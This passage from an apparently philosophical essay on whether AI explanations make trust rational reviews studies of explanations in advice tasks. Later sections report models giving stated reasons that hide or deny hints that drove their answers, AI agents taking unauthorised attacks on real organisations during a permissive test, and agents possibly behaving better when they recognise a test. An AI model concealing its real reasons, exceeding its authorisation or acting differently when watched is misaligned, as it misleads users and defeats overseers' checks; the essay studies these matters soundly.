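| Car prices: separate assessments | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% |
| Factual questions: explanations | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Factual questions: sources | 67.2% → 73.4% | 78.2% → 68.2% |

Only the sources made people follow correct advice more and incorrect advice less, even though participants opened a source in fewer than 30% of cases. A source gives people something to compare with the answer, whereas Theta's explanations were more of its own text. When sources and explanations appeared together, people followed 76.9% of the incorrect answers, so the explanations seem to have undone most of the sources' benefit.

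People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

These two experiments are evidence against the idea that giving users an explanation generally makes their trust more rational. They are weaker evidence against the explainability view, which requires a *correct* explanation of why the system produced its output. Theta's explanations were only arguments for its answers, and Kim and colleagues obtained the incorrect explanations by asking ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct. A defender of the explainability view can say that the participants never got the required kind of explanation, though most users of current chatbots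 don't get one either.

The Simple View concerns rational trust in a system, whereas these experiments record whether people follow a particular piece of advice when it is wrong. A trustworthy system is sometimes wrong, so someone who rationally trusts it will follow some of its mistakes. Someone who accepted all the advice about car prices would have been right 75% of the time, while the best-performing group in the experiment averaged 66.9%. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so their main fault was too little trust. A summary of the system's record might have helped them more than an explanation did. This favours Baron's view, at least where the system is better at the task than its users and they have no good way to identify its mistakes.

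### Problems where users can check the argument

Users can sometimes identify an AI's mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered every question, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of its answers were right and four were wrong. One group of 20 students saw only the answers. Of the other three groups, one also saw ChatGPT's explanations, one saw explanations by human experts, and one saw the probability ChatGPT assigned to each option.

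| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT's explanations helped the students both when its answers were right and when they were wrong, so the students can't just have become more willing to agree with it. They were also the only group to score above the 60% they would have got by always accepting ChatGPT's answer. The car-price experiment tested for this result but didn't find it.

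Explanations didn't have the same benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. In one experiment with 100 students, a language model's explanations didn't significantly improve on its answers alone. When the model was wrong, students who saw its explanations found the right answer only 16.2% of the time. In another experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: without help, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation too. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer. Adding the explanation left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised their confidence, which the answer alone had not done.

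The difference probably arises because a logic question and an argument about it are both in words. A student who reads that a conclusion follows from two premises can look at the premises and see whether it does. To check a sentence about rotating triangles, the student has to turn it back into a picture, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest this explanation but can't confirm it, because the experiments also differed in the AI models and the quality of the explanations. The groups of 20 were also small.

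An older experiment fits the same pattern. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) analysed data from 2019 in which 4,302 people without medical training classified sentences from radiology reports as normal or abnormal. A simple program suggested an answer, and its explanations listed the words that had influenced it most, such as "clear" and "normal". The explanations improved people's answers, mainly for sentences that people without the program had tended to get wrong. People can check such explanations without medical training, for example by seeing whether "normal" describes the part of the body in question.

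These results are the best experimental support for the explainability view, but they support it only for tasks where users can judge the explanation for themselves. Even on these tasks, the students who saw ChatGPT's explanations failed to find the right answer in more than half of the cases where ChatGPT was wrong. The results also don't show that the students trusted ChatGPT more rationally, because a student who works through an argument and accepts it has a reason to choose that answer whether or not ChatGPT is trustworthy. The same is true of the justifications that Muralidharan and Savulescu recommend.

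### Radiologists and written reasoning

Radiologists know enough to assess a written argument about a scan as well as the image itself. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and a CT or MRI image. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or to see one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

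Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their data only partly support this conclusion. GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, getting 80% of the cases right instead of 75%, so the radiologists who saw that reasoning had better advice as well as more explanation. When the diagnosis and any explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time if they saw a single diagnosis. The reasoning therefore did not make them noticeably better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than a single diagnosis did. It compares much more favorably with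 the ranked list, whose first suggestion radiologists followed 80.0% of the time when it and its explanation were wrong.

The researchers tried to control for the difference in the quality of the advice. The step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But when they kept only the cases on which all three kinds of output were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect (accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with a single diagnosis). They point out that this check also discards the cases where the form of the advice could have mattered most.

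The experiment shows that the way a system presents its reasons can change how often experts follow its mistakes, and that a list of plausible options can be worse than no explanation. It provides weaker evidence that reasons help experts detect mistakes. GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, so, as with the car prices, many participants would have done better by trusting it more.

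### Whether stated reasons match what drove the answer

A user may trust a model because its stated reasons match those a good radiologist would give. This trust is sound only if those reasons influenced the model's answer. As described earlier, researchers often use hints to test whether they did.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports results for 12 reasoning models and six types of hint. A reasoning model writes out its working, which users may not see, before it writes an answer. The hint appeared in the working 87.5% of the time but in the answer only 28.6% of the time. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, and a keyword can appear without any acknowledgement that the hint mattered. The paper also cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

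*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work that found a problem worse than omission. Models wrote that they saw no hints in a question when they had demonstrably used one.

For example, suppose a family doctor writes on a scan request that a spot is probably cancer. A chatbot reads the request along with the scan, adopts the doctor's suggestion, and reports cancer, but gives the spot's ragged edge as its reason. The radiologist will think the chatbot has confirmed the doctor's suspicion from the image, when it has only repeated it.

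Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of cancer start out even and the family doctor is four times as likely to write such a note if the spot is cancer as if it is harmless. The note then raises the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If an independent reading of "cancer" is nine times as likely for a cancer as for a harmless spot, it would raise the odds further to 36 to 1, or about 97%. If the chatbot copied the note, the radiologist will believe the probability is about 97% when the evidence supports only 80%.

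Reading the model's reasoning as well as its answer would often reveal the hint, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* mentions research on models' internal activity which found that some models settle on an answer early and then produce reasoning that doesn't change it. *Lie to Me* mentions a distinction between how faithful a model's reasoning is and how easily people can monitor the model by reading that reasoning. A model's reasoning may appear faithful and still leave out a factor that affected the answer.

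These findings make the explainability view's standard harder to meet, because an answer that leaves out the decisive hint isn't a correct explanation, however convincing it is. They are less of a problem for Baron, because a trial that compares a chatbot's readings with biopsy results will count its mistakes whatever reasons it gives. But the trial has to include the request forms, because a trial that used only the scans would miss the mistakes the chatbot makes by copying other doctors.

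The radiologist can still check whether the spot's edge is ragged enough to suggest cancer, but shouldn't take one good reason as evidence that the chatbot will give good reasons next time.

### High scores and consistent answers

If users can't rely on stated reasons, they have more reason to rely on test results, but a single score can also mislead them. Suppose a scan reader gets 97% of test scans right on one try, and researchers then run the same test five times.

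The reader would get 97% of scans right on a single try whether it always failed on the same 3% or had an independent 3% chance of failing on each try. In the first case, it would get 97% of scans right all five times, and in the second, about 0.97⁵, or 86%.

The figure that matters depends on how people use the system. The single-try score matters to a doctor who needs one reading of one scan. A patient who has a suspicious spot scanned every three months needs every reading to be right, so the five-try figure is closer to that patient's situation. A reliabilist can easily accept this, because the two figures measure reliability at different tasks. But a headline score alone may not be the sound inductive basis that Baron requires.

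A model can also score well and still be weak at tasks that nobody thought to test because people find them easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) uses 2,876 questions about images that people find easy, and it found consistent weaknesses in models' perception. The questions concern everyday perception, so the results don't measure how often a scan reader will fail, but they show that models can make mistakes that people wouldn't. That is a reason to test a scan reader on obvious findings as well as subtle ones.

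Such mistakes may also have a disproportionate effect on trust. Everett and colleagues report that people's trust in an AI system declines quickly when they see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. A doctor who sees a good AI reader miss something obvious may stop trusting it, while a colleague who has seen only its successes trusts it too much, even if both have the same access to its explanations.

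### An agent's answers and its conduct

An agent's answers to test questions may not match its conduct, so anyone deciding whether to trust it also needs to know how it acts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in its *Incident Report* (2026) that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test in July 2026. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters, as it does when it tests what models can do.

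In October, AISI published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised attack. The test conditions were deliberately permissive, so the incident doesn't show how often agents would do something similar in a hospital.

Suppose a hospital asks an agent whether such an attack would be harmful, and the agent correctly says yes. On Simion and Kelp's account, this answer is only indirect evidence that the agent is trustworthy, because a disposition to meet obligations concerns what the agent does in the relevant circumstances. An agent could give good moral reasons when asked and still act against them at work. Records of its conduct are more direct evidence for or against its trustworthiness.

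The obvious lesson is to test what agents do, though tests could also mislead if an agent behaves better when it recognises one. Even thousands of trials without a fault could then be poor evidence of how the agent will act at work. A hospital would need records of the agent's ordinary work, which it could get only by first letting the agent do that work.
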